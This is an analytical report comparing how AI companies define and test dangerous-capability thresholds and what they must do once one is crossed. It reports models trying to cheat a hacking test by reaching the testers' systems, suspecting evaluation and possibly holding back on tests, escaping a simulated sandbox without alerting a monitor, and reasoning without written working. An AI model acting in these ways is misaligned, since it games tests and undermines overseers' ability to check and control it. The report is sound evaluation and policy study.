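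The Forum found full agreement only on the importance of measuring uplift for people with little skill. It acknowledges that developers must still judge for themselves how much uplift is significant, which makes them harder to compare. It also calls the choice of baseline an open question. Because an attacker would still need a laboratory and dangerous materials, the Forum recommends using the shared threshold mainly to decide when to do more testing or add safeguards.

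The Forum has an interest in emphasising what these thresholds have in common, because its members wrote them. But it published the caveats alongside the claim, and together they give a fair picture. The companies largely worry about the same hazard and the same people causing it, but they use different cut-offs.

Several of the remaining differences could change a decision, including whether the baseline moves. Suppose a company treats a gain of ten percentage points in non-experts' success rate as material, and each new public model raises that rate by five points. No model reaches the threshold if it is compared with the tools already available, but the second model does if the comparison is with the tools of 2021. The Forum calls the problem with a moving baseline a "shifting goalpost". It could affect a whole industry at once, because each company's release would raise the baseline for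 the others.

A fixed baseline has the opposite weakness. Once attackers can get the same help from a freely available model, restricting a new one prevents less harm, and the Forum warns that a baseline fixed to one year may be too inflexible in the long run. Still, a fixed baseline seems safer for deciding when a model has become dangerous. A company can consider what rivals' models add when it decides how to respond, without understating the danger.

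OpenAI's threshold covers help with creating a biological or chemical threat, while Anthropic's also requires help with deploying it. A model that helped novices make a weapon but not release it could cross OpenAI's threshold without crossing Anthropic's.

Sometimes the companies use the same word for different levels. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework uses "High" for helping novices with known threats and "Critical" for new threats or full automation. In Microsoft's 2025 wording, a model was already "Critical" if it significantly lowered the barriers for a low-skilled person to develop and deliver a known weapon. Meta's "Critical" level depends partly on context. A model reaches it if developing the model further could substantially contribute to a catastrophe, or if releasing it could uniquely enable one and Meta cannot reduce the risk. A journalist who reads that one company's model is "High"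 and another's is "Critical" therefore cannot tell from the labels which is more capable.

Meta also lowered its main threshold in 2026. A model used to meet it if the model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, meaning that it was essential to the outcome. Now a model meets it if the model would "substantially contribute", meaning that it was a material factor. An attacker with several good sources of help might not need any one of them, so no single model might have met the old threshold. The same revision loosened what Meta must do after a model crosses the threshold.

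### Cyberattacks

The cyber thresholds range from a single sentence to a numbered test. Google DeepMind's threshold requires a model to provide enough uplift with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". Like the biological threshold, it leaves the amount of harm undefined.

OpenAI describes abilities in more detail. A model reaches Tier 2 if it substantially helps small organisations by removing the bottlenecks that limit their attacks. It could do this by automating entire operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or by finding and exploiting useful vulnerabilities by itself. A model reaches Tier 3 if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack given only a general goal.

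Meta first tests a model on simple hacking puzzles, each with a single target and few defences. The model gets ten attempts at each puzzle, and Meta estimates the chance that at least one succeeds (pass@10). If the result is below 75 percent in every category of puzzle, Meta rates the model as moderate risk or lower. Otherwise, Meta provisionally rates it as high risk and moves on to harder tests.

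The 75 percent is a lower bar than it sounds. If *p* is the chance of solving a puzzle on one attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in ten is

*1 − (1 − p)¹⁰*

The chance of at least one success in ten attempts reaches 75 percent when *p*, the chance of success on each attempt, is only about 13 percent. A model could therefore fail most of its attempts and still go on to the harder tests. That is sensible for an early warning, since an attacker can also try ten times. But if another company allowed only one attempt, a model would need a 75 percent chance of success on that attempt to reach the same figure.

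The harder tests are closer to real attacks. Meta would, for example, rate a model high risk if it completed at least one attack on a simulated corporate network without triggering an alarm, or if it produced working code to exploit a critical flaw in popular software. A model that produced such code once, on its own, would be high risk at Meta and probably in Tier 2 at OpenAI, but a single success would not put it in Tier 3. At Google DeepMind, its rating would depend on how much harm the company expected to follow. Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold.

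### Automated AI research

AI that can do AI research could shorten the time available to deal with every other danger. Anthropic's threshold for such AI is crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It is also crossed if AI progress becomes at least twice as fast, plausibly because of automation, and seems likely to accelerate further.

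Anthropic defines "twice as fast" as two years' progress in one year. In its example, companies normally triple both the computing power they use and the efficiency of their methods each year, for a combined ninefold gain. Two such years would produce a gain of 9 × 9, so a company would need about an 81-fold gain in one year. Progress must also be twice as fast as the best sustained rate Anthropic saw before AI contributed much to the research.

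Anthropic revised this threshold in April 2026 and again in July. The July revision covers the case where AI tools only make up for a slowdown elsewhere. Suppose progress continues at ninefold a year, but would fall to threefold without those tools. Anthropic would not count this as a crossing under the second test, because it wants to detect when AI begins to speed up its own development dramatically, and here the overall pace has not changed. The logic is consistent, but it means that AI could be doing much of the useful research before the speed threshold is crossed.

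Google DeepMind has two thresholds for the same danger. A model crosses the first if people have used it to make AI progress "substantially" faster than historical rates, and the second if it can fully automate the work of "any team" improving AI at Google for about the same total cost. Models that could do all of a company's research at four times the cost of its staff would cross Anthropic's threshold but probably not Google DeepMind's second one. But "any team" might mean one team or every team, and if it means one, Google DeepMind's second threshold could be easier to cross than Anthropic's.

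Meta treats automated research as a way of losing control, since new abilities could appear faster than the company can test them. It looks more closely at a model that consistently completes software tasks that would take a professional two hours or more. It then considers whether the model can do work typical of a senior research engineer at Meta. Meta also considers whether progress is accelerating, which it would judge by how quickly models reach top scores on new benchmarks. The threshold is within six months of a benchmark's release, on at least two recent benchmarks in each of several fields. This is easy to check, but the result depends on how hard designers make the benchmarks.

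OpenAI made AI self-improvement one of the three categories in its Preparedness Framework. Its newer document places the subject under loss of control, where the tiers combine skill with deception. To reach Tier 2, a model must be about as useful as a human expert on long, complex tasks and able to evade monitoring reliably. A model that excelled at research but could not evade monitoring would not reach Tier 2.

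### Loss of control

The thresholds for loss of control differ in how much a company must know before it treats a model as dangerous. Google DeepMind's threshold applies when a model understands its situation and can get around basic oversight well enough that the company "cannot rule out" the model seriously undermining human control, so uncertainty is enough. OpenAI's Tier 2 describes a model that "demonstrates the capability to reliably evade detection", which seems to require evidence that the model can do it. OpenAI says it has sometimes treated a threshold as crossed when it was unsure, so it may be more cautious in practice than its wording requires.

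Anthropic's threshold also depends on how people use the model. It applies to AI systems with some ability to act independently and deceive, but only if people rely on them heavily and give them wide access to sensitive assets. The systems must also plausibly be able to carry out sabotage that would make a later global catastrophe much more likely. A company could therefore cross the threshold without building a more capable model, by putting its current model in charge of training and testing the next one.

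## Would two companies classify the same model alike?

Two companies would probably agree that the best models of 2026 could help a novice make a known biological weapon. They could easily disagree about whether the same model could help experts make a new one, partly because their thresholds are worded differently. Each company also chooses its own tests, decides how hard to try to draw out the model's abilities, and judges what result is high enough to cross the threshold.

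The Frontier Model Forum advises companies to combine several kinds of evidence, since one test is unlikely to settle whether a model has crossed a biological threshold. But it acknowledged in May 2025 that nobody yet knew which combination was enough. Two companies can therefore follow the advice and still classify the same model differently.

### From exam questions to laboratory work

The cheapest indicator is a question set. Testers ask a model many biology questions and count its correct answers, often comparing its score with that of human experts. One widely used set, the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), covers practical problems in virology experiments.

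OpenAI and Anthropic test their models on similar biological subjects, as shown in their system cards, the testing reports they publish with their models. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), on a model for life-science research, lists tests of virology troubleshooting, laboratory protocols, and knowledge of biological risks. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 includes virology tasks, questions about biological weapons, and LAB-Bench, a public set of questions about laboratory research.

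Even if two companies ask a model identical questions, their scoring rules can change the result. Suppose each question has five statements, and the model must pick out all the true ones. A model that judges each statement correctly 90 percent of the time, independently of the others, gets every statement right on 0.9⁵, or 59 percent, of the questions. With partial credit, it would score 90 percent. If both companies start to worry at 75 percent, only the one that gives partial credit will worry about this model.

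In expert red-teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help from a model and then judge how useful it was. The Frontier Model Forum considers this well suited to testing whether a model can produce or assess ideas for biological threats. But the result depends on what the specialist already knows. A virologist can spot a wrong answer and ask again, so the model may seem more useful than it would be to a novice. It may also seem less useful, because the virologist may already know things that would teach a novice a great deal. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic supplemented its own red-teaming with an exercise involving the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body.

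An uplift trial, which compares people with and without the model, comes closest to what most of the thresholds describe. The result depends on the task and on whom the researchers recruit, just as test positivity depended on whom a state tested. Most published trials have asked people to write a plan, which is cheaper and safer than having them carry it out.

Two companies could draw opposite conclusions from Anthropic's virology trial of Claude Mythos Preview. According to an online summary, *Section 2*, average scores ranged from 27 percent for the control group to 68 percent with Mythos Preview working as an agent, able to carry out a series of steps by itself. But participants with help from Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for those who used Claude Opus 4.6. A company that looked at the scores could conclude that the model gave significant help, while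 one that wanted to see a workable plan could conclude that it didn't, since a single critical failure might ruin an attempt.

### Bringing out a model's full ability

Elicitation is the effort testers make to bring out everything a model can do. Without it, a low score can mean either that the model lacks an ability or that it didn't use it. Suppose a model refuses 40 percent of the questions in a biology test and answers 80 percent of the rest correctly. Its score is 0.6 × 0.8, or 48 percent. A version that never refuses and is just as accurate scores 80 percent. A thief who stole the weights could also remove the refusals, so the second score is the better guide to danger.

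Testers can also write better instructions, give the model software tools or let it work for longer. Seven of the twelve frameworks that METR compared in December 2025 stated an intention to bring out a model's full capabilities during testing. The frameworks from Magic, Naver, Cohere, xAI and NVIDIA did not.

Test results can depend heavily on which version of a model the testers receive. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra with and without its safeguards before its release in November 2026. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an early version with the outer filters switched off rarely refused requests for help with evading screening, the checks meant to stop people from buying dangerous genetic material. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied an updated version that refused every such request. The update improved the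 model's safeguards, but it is not evidence that the model knew less biology.

Testers can also overestimate a model. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models from several companies, once gave a model a hacking test that a setup mistake had made impossible to solve. AISI found that the model tried to cheat by running code on an outside service to get into its testing systems. If a model gets the answers this way and nobody notices, it will appear to have a skill it has not shown.

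### The first possible crossings, in 2025

In 2025, the leading companies began to treat the danger to novices' limits as real, but they mostly acted on doubt instead of proof.

| Company and model | What the company decided | Basis for the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | Could not rule out a crossing, so applied stricter safeguards | Uplift trials, expert red-teaming and question sets |
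| OpenAI, ChatGPT agent | Treated the model as High | Precaution, without definitive evidence of a crossing |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Reported an early warning and added safeguards | Signs that the model was nearing the threshold |
| xAI, Grok 4 | Filtered requests about biological and chemical weapons | Mainly question sets, with no declared crossing |

Anthropic acted first, in May. Among other tests, the company checked whether Opus 4 helped people plan to acquire biological weapons. Anthropic could not rule out that the model had crossed the threshold for helping people with basic technical training, and released it under stricter safeguards called ASL-3.

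METR quotes OpenAI's finding that versions of deep research, a tool for long online investigations, were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices before OpenAI added safeguards. Then, in July, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, which could operate a computer, as having reached the High level, though it stated that it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

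Google and xAI are harder to compare with these two. Google deliberately set its early-warning level below its threshold, so reaching that level was a reason for more caution and testing, not a finding that Gemini could enable an attack. xAI had no comparable threshold for help to novices, so it could publish high exam scores and add filters without deciding whether Grok 4 provided significant uplift.

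These companies could have agreed about the evidence and still given different public verdicts. "Could not rule out" is a much easier standard to meet than "has crossed", and an early warning is a different standard from both. So an outsider could not use the four announcements to rank the models by danger.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Better evidence on those models came in February 2026, when Hong, Kleinman and colleagues reported a randomised trial in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. The trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, with 39 four-hour sessions. Most of the 153 participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques.

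The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4. The other 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked. The models ran without their safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous exchanges. Everyone got four hours of training in using AI, but no laboratory instructions or help from staff. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

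The five tasks modelled the main steps of reverse genetics, in which a scientist makes a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers used a virus not known to cause disease. The main measure was whether participants completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI succeeded (5.2 percent), compared with five without it (6.6 percent). The numbers were so small that two more successes in the AI group would have reversed the order.

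AI did seem to help with parts of the work. In the AI group, 69 percent completed the cell-growing task, compared with 55 percent of the other group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also finished it about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6.

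Hong and colleagues had chosen the models for their high scores on tests such as the VCT, and from those scores one would have expected a larger effect. Experts and skilled forecasters predicted that 27 percent of the AI group and 12 percent of the internet group would complete the core tasks. But the models often recommended the wrong DNA sequences and materials, and novices may not have known enough to notice. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

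The trial does not show that companies were wrong to treat their 2025 models as dangerous. Anthropic claimed only that it could not rule out significant help from Opus 4, and the trial is consistent with that claim. So few people succeeded that the trial had about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks. It could easily have missed an effect that a company would consider serious.

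The trial also shows how two companies could agree on the evidence and the cut-off but classify the model differently. Suppose each company defines significant uplift as doubling a novice's chance of success at a typical task. One company adds safeguards unless the whole plausible range is below 2, while the other adds them only if the whole range is above 2. With a range of 0.7 to 2.6, only the first company adds safeguards. If a larger trial narrowed the range to 1.1 to 1.7, both would treat the model as below the threshold.

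The cautious company therefore has a reason to run better trials, since more precise results could free it from unnecessary safeguards. The other company has the opposite incentive, because a small, uncertain trial will almost never show that its model has crossed the threshold. So a threshold should specify how certain a company must be, as well as how much uplift is too much.

The trial makes it hard to defend the claim that the 2025 models had definitely crossed a threshold for novices. It is weaker evidence about an actual attack. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, which would make the work easier than it would be for a real attacker. But the participants had little time to learn to use AI well, and a determined attacker might do better. Hong and colleagues warn against using the results as a worst-case estimate. Models have also improved greatly since then, so a company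 cannot use the trial to justify removing safeguards from its 2026 models.

The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include the makers of these models, helped fund the trial and had a representative on its advisory board. Funders had no authority over the design, and the researchers registered their main measure before the trial began, so they are less likely to have picked it because it gave a reassuring result.

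### The harder question in 2026

By late 2026, Anthropic no longer presented its lower biological threshold, CB-1, as the difficult decision. CB-1 covers help with known weapons, and the higher threshold, CB-2, covers help with new ones. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon. But Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one.

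Three weeks later, Anthropic reached the same verdict on Claude Opus 5.5, largely by comparing it with Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 describes its test results as only modestly different from those of Mythos 5.1 and notes that it had several of the same disqualifying weaknesses. Comparing a model with its predecessor sensibly saves effort, but small changes add up. If each release were 10 percent better than the last, no single comparison would show a large change, yet the eighth release after the original would be more than twice as good as the original.

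For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, Anthropic asked teams of experts to spend up to 16 hours on difficult research problems with the model's help. One problem involved bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, and another involved rare earths. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the results:

| Measure | Result with Mythos 5.2 |
|---|---|
| Estimated time to reproduce the reports without the model | 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5 |
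| Participants who could not have finished in time without it | 27 of 32, by their own account |
| Highest feasibility score for any report so far | 3 out of 10 |
| Main weakness | Poor judgment about which ideas were new and which details mattered |

Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2. Mowshowitz, a commentator who reviews system cards, agreed. But he reasonably asked what higher number would have changed the decision, and reasonably doubted that this method would catch a sudden jump in ability in advance.

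Another company might have weighed the same results differently. Meta's threshold for new biological weapons concerns how much a model speeds up the work, and doing about three weeks of work in two days looks like a substantial speed-up. But speed is of little use if the resulting plans are not feasible, so Meta could also reasonably decide the model had not crossed its threshold.

Anthropic's verdict on the earlier Mythos 5 is a clearer case. The company thought the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers without safeguards, but still placed it below CB-2. Such help would probably cross Meta's threshold for skilled groups making known weapons. According to its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic also revised its threshold for new weapons in 2026, so even its own verdicts from different months may not be strictly comparable.

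OpenAI looks for different evidence at its higher level, Critical. A model can reach that level by making a biological threat without human intervention. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) lists separate biology tests for High and Critical, followed by others for information only. Turner's *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) describes an exploratory test of how much simulated laboratory work GPT-6.2 Astra could do by itself, using harmless organisms. In another test, the model had to predict the results of 21 unpublished experiments.

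A model could do well on OpenAI's simulated laboratory work and badly on Anthropic's exercise, or the reverse, because the first tests whether it can follow a long procedure without help and the second tests whether it can give an expert team a good new idea. SecureBio found that GPT-6.2 Astra was highly capable in biology but not distinctly better than earlier models, which resembles Anthropic's account of its own recent progress. This similarity doesn't settle whether Anthropic would place GPT-6.2 below CB-2, or whether OpenAI would place Mythos 5.2 below Critical.

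Google DeepMind's classification of Gemini 4 would also depend on how many people the company expected to attempt an attack, because its threshold is based on expected harm.

### Models that suspect a test

All of these comparisons assume that a model makes the same effort in a test as it would for a real user. That assumption is becoming less safe. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reported that several properties that help people oversee AI systems were weakening. A Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), says that in 96 percent of episodes in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be under evaluation. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that an evaluator was reading it.

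A model can consider that it might be in a test without behaving differently as a result. To look for such an effect, Anthropic examined the model's internal activity during tests of its behaviour. It found signs that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice in 43 percent of transcripts from Mythos 5.2, up from 36 percent for Opus 5.5. The LessWrong writer cheema (2026) reports these figures in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* and objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction.

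The 96 percent and 43 percent figures both come from tests of how a model behaves, not what it knows about biology. But a model that suspects it is being tested could also hold back on a biology test. Suppose two models could each answer 60 percent of a set of questions, and both companies use a cut-off of 50 percent. The first model suspects a test on 96 percent of the questions and deliberately fails a quarter of those it could have answered. Its score is 60 × (1 − 0.96 × 0.25), or about 46 percent. The second suspects a test on only 36 percent of the questions and holds back at the same rate, so it scores about 55 percent. Only the second model crosses the cut-off, although both have the same ability.

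There is no evidence that Mythos 5.2 held back in its biology tests, but companies may find this harder to check. Testers can read a model's written reasoning for signs that it is holding back, but AISI found that GPT-6 Astra could solve, without writing down its working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best was about six minutes. The findings come from *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a technical report in which Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that some of the properties that make models easier to oversee were weakening faster than the team had expected.

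Differences in test design can also lead two companies to classify the same model differently. One company might use realistic tasks that the model mistakes for ordinary work, while another uses obvious exam questions. If the model behaves differently when it suspects a test, the results will partly reflect how realistic each company's tests were. Companies can check for this by retesting the model with more effort to draw out its ability, or by comparing its test results with its performance in ordinary use.

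### One test for several companies' models

Outside bodies have given the same tests to models from different companies, but not to determine whether each model had crossed its developer's threshold. By December 2025, AISI had studied more than 30 frontier systems in subjects that included chemistry and biology, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Hong and colleagues cite a 2025 comparison by Justen in which leading models outperformed experts on several biology question sets. Their own trial showed why such a result does not establish that novices would benefit.

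Hong and colleagues' trial also included models from three companies, but participants could switch between them or use several at once. The result is therefore an estimate for the models as a group and cannot be used to rank them. A trial that gave each group one company's model would allow a direct comparison, but with success rates near 5 percent, it would need many more participants.

SecureBio runs the same biology test on models from ten developers. The test uses 542 specialist-written prompts, some dangerous and some harmless, and records which ones each model refuses. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports that most models behaved steadily between 6 October and 5 November 2026. The exception was an Anthropic model, which went from answering about 37 percent of harmless prompts to 57 percent in early November.

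This makes the models' refusals comparable, but refusals measure safeguards, not ability. A weak model that answers every dangerous question may pose less risk than a strong model that refuses nearly all of them, if someone can get past those refusals. The test is useful for checking how companies respond to a dangerous capability, including after release, when the figures in a system card may no longer be accurate.

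AISI has also compared how well models could break out of a simulated sandbox, a restricted computing environment, without alerting a monitor. In the least protected version, Mythos 5.2 succeeded in 45 percent of the attempts it carried out, while earlier models succeeded in less than 15 percent. An unreleased or unidentified model that AISI called DERWENT reached 32 percent, but AISI did not disclose its developer, so outsiders cannot use that result to compare companies.

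Even here, the result depends on whether refusals count as attempts. AISI left out the episodes in which a model refused, and Mythos 5.2 refused in 64 percent of its episodes. If it refused equally often in the least protected sandbox, its rate of undetected escape there drops from 45 percent to about 16 percent once refusals are included. The 45 percent rate is a better measure of what the model can do, while the 16 percent rate better reflects what it did when asked. Two companies could therefore use the same test and 30 percent cut-off, and only the one that left out refusals would find that Mythos 5.2 had crossed it.

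## What must a company do once a threshold is crossed?

Once a company decides a model is dangerous, it can add safeguards before release, protect the weights more tightly, limit the model's use inside the company, or stop releasing or developing it. In December 2025, all twelve companies with published frameworks planned some safeguards on release, but METR found that fewer had set conditions for stopping.

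| Response | Companies | Missing from |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on release | 12 | None |
| Protection of weights | 11 | Naver |
| Conditions for halting release | 9 | Magic, Cohere, NVIDIA |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Naver, Cohere, Amazon, xAI |

Only Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft had conditions for halting both the release and the training of a model. Even if a company withholds a model, thieves could steal its weights, or the model could do damage while staff are testing it. Amazon, for example, promises not to release a model whose risks it cannot control, but METR found no condition under which Amazon would stop training one.

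### Safeguards, security and internal use

Most companies say what a model's safeguards must achieve before release. OpenAI's must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and Microsoft's must reduce the risk to medium on the company's own scale. Google DeepMind requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the remaining risk is acceptable. An internal body must approve the safety case before release.

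xAI set numbers instead. It would release a model only if the model answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and was dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. These limits are easier to check than "sufficiently minimize", but a precise limit can still be lenient. A model that lied 49 percent of the time on MASK would pass.

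Google DeepMind protects model weights using security levels based on a scale from RAND. It recommends level 2 for models that cross its biological, cyber or manipulation thresholds, level 3 for models that substantially speed up AI research, and level 4 for models that automate it. xAI aims to stop a "motivated non-state actor", which excludes government spies. G42's highest level is meant to resist state-backed thieves. Before Meta replaced its framework in April 2026, it promised to protect its most dangerous models as far as was technically feasible and "commercially practicable", so cost could limit the protection.

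A stolen model is equally dangerous whichever company it came from. If two companies have similar models and only one can keep out a foreign intelligence service, that service will presumably steal from the other.

Companies have fewer rules about using dangerous models internally. At OpenAI, a model that reaches the High level for cyberattacks needs safeguards against its own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use. Google DeepMind requires a safety case for large-scale internal use, but only for models that cross its thresholds for AI research.

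### How firm are the promises?

Some of the promises METR counts are much stronger than others. Microsoft wrote that it "will pause development and deployment" if it finds a risk it cannot sufficiently mitigate. Google DeepMind lists examples of when it would consider a model's risk acceptable for further development or release. Readers can infer that Google DeepMind would stop in other cases, but the company does not quite promise to.

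OpenAI's wording is the most direct. If a model reaches its Critical level, the company must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. But this instruction appears in a column headed "guidelines", and OpenAI decides what the standard is. Elsewhere, the framework requires safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk during development, so specifying them would not be enough.

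The people who can approve exceptions mostly work for the company. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations. The chief executive, or someone they appoint, makes the final decision and can accept any remaining risk. A board committee oversees these decisions. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could approve temporary measures that gave the same level of assurance as the required ones. Google DeepMind leaves the decision to "the appropriate governance function", without saying who that is.

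OpenAI employees can ask for a summary of the test results and of the group's recommendation, and they can report suspected violations. These are useful checks, but an employee cannot block a release. The group can also ask outside experts for advice, which it does not have to follow.

### Scoring the frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a study that first appeared in December 2025, tried to measure how much the companies had committed to. Six researchers, most of them at the risk-management organisation SaferAI, scored the twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. They gave quotations and reasons for each of the 780 scores so that others could check them.

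Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. The gap between the median and the best practices already in use (the "peer ceiling") varied by area.

| Area | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16 percent | 47 percent |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17 percent | 39 percent |
| Treating risks | 21 percent | 54 percent |
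| Governance | 20 percent | 75 percent |

Most required responses fall under risk treatment. The researchers found that companies tended to promise to develop safeguards instead of specifying them in advance, and used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development. It was often unclear who had the final say. Companies fell furthest short in governance, where they could have borrowed well-established practices from other industries. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit.

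A low score does not show that a company behaves recklessly, because the researchers scored written commitments, which may not match what companies do. They checked whether each commitment was present, not how good it was, and they acknowledge that scoring involved subjective judgment. Aviation and nuclear power have had decades to develop their practices, so 100 percent may be an unrealistic target for AI. The peer ceiling is a fairer benchmark because at least one company has already made each commitment it includes.

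The study is most useful for judging whether outsiders could hold a company to its commitments. This now matters legally because California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though the researchers note that what counts as a violation is still unclear. A company that says it "may consider" a pause probably runs less legal risk than one that promises to pause, so the law could give companies a reason to keep their commitments vague.

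### When a rival releases a dangerous model

Several companies measure their risk against their competitors', and the researchers warned that this could weaken standards across the industry. OpenAI has the most explicit clause allowing a company to relax its own requirements if a rival releases a comparable model without similar safeguards.

OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. It may then lower its own requirements for that capability, but only if three conditions hold:

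- OpenAI judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's and shares information to support that claim.

The case for such a clause is that one company's restraint may do little good if attackers can get the same help elsewhere. If two companies have equally capable models, the stricter one's safeguards might stop 90 percent of attackers and the laxer one's half. An attacker who tries both models will be blocked by both 45 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.5), assuming the chances are independent, and will succeed the other 55 percent. If the laxer company had no safeguards, he would always succeed, and the stricter company's safeguards would inconvenience its legitimate customers without reducing the total risk.

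The argument is weaker when the rival has partial safeguards. Suppose the stricter company relaxed its own safeguards until they stopped only 60 percent of attackers. These would still be more protective than the rival's, but the attacker's chance of success would rise from 55 to 70 percent. OpenAI's first condition should rule out that change, so it is the most important of the three. But OpenAI decides for itself whether an increase in risk is meaningful.

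The main objection is that a company's minimum standard then depends on its laxest rival. If one developer releases a model whose safeguards stop half of attackers, others with the same clause could lower theirs to just above half. If another developer then releases a model whose safeguards stop only a fifth, they could all go lower still, if they judged the extra risk to be small. The whole industry could end up with weaker safeguards without any company breaking its own rules.

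In the pandemic model by Holtz and colleagues, by contrast, a strict state tightened its restrictions when its neighbour loosened. A state can do that because its restrictions reduce infections among its own residents, wherever the virus came from. A company's filters cannot stop someone from using a rival's model, so the company gains little by tightening them and may lose customers.

OpenAI can also take rivals into account without using the clause. When the Safety Advisory Group assesses ordinary safeguards, it considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", including other companies' models that have crossed the same thresholds. A rival's release could therefore make OpenAI's existing safeguards look sufficient, and this part of the framework does not require OpenAI to announce that it relied on the comparison.

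Google DeepMind has a looser provision for security. In the version METR quoted, the company may consider a model's weights adequately protected if their protection matches or exceeds that given to "other models with similar capabilities or risk profiles". It does not have to show that a rival has already increased the danger, and it does not say which model it would use for comparison, so matching the rival with the weakest protection could be enough. Google DeepMind also says the whole frontier AI field must adopt the level 4 security it recommends for models that fully automate AI research.

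### What Anthropic stopped promising to do alone

Anthropic once had one of the firmest halting rules. Under version 2.2 of its policy, a model that crossed the lower weapons threshold needed the ASL-3 safeguards. If Anthropic could not put them in place immediately, and temporary measures were not enough, it would withdraw the model and replace it with a less capable one. If it could not protect the model's weights, it would delete them.

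It would also stop training any model of comparable or greater ability until its security met the ASL-3 standard. This closely followed METR's original idea.

Since version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, released in February 2026, Anthropic no longer commits to taking alone the measures it thinks the whole industry should take. It fears that if it paused alone, less careful developers would set the pace of AI development.

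Anthropic still promises to take many measures on its own, including filters, access controls and security for models that can help people make known weapons. Its risk reports may also give the public more evidence about particular models than its old policy did.

OpenAI's competitor clause and Anthropic's rewrite respond to the same worry. OpenAI keeps its requirement but reserves the right to relax it after a rival releases a dangerous model. Anthropic limited its commitments in advance, so the narrower promise applies whether or not a rival acts.

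Anthropic's change is candid, since a promise to pause offers little protection if the company would abandon it under pressure. But a firm promise gives employees and outsiders something to cite when a company is tempted to continue. If every developer says it will accept the strictest measures only once the others do, no developer has to adopt them first.

### OpenAI's first Critical model

OpenAI's halting rule faced its first real test in August 2026, when *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra, an upcoming model, had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. OpenAI was already tightening its security because models it was testing had broken into another company's systems earlier that summer.

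| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out Critical, and paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements |
| 18 August | Reported a two-week pause in some training, with its largest planned run still on hold |
| 28 August | Restarted the large run |
| 1 September | Announced that Astra met the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were sufficient for release |
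| 3 September | Released the model as GPT-6 Astra |

The pauses were partial. The Straits Times' *OpenAI pauses AI model work amid cyber concerns* (2026) accurately described the first as affecting "some internal work". Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said that the two-week pause covered training the latest models meant for release with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results. Smaller-scale training and tests continued while the largest run was on hold.

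The threshold did not cause all of these measures. OpenAI said the two-week pause followed the security incident and was meant to strengthen its training systems. The Critical threshold more clearly caused the restrictions on Astra itself. From 7 August, for example, OpenAI required monitoring during Astra's training and tests, and whenever anyone ran it with software tools.

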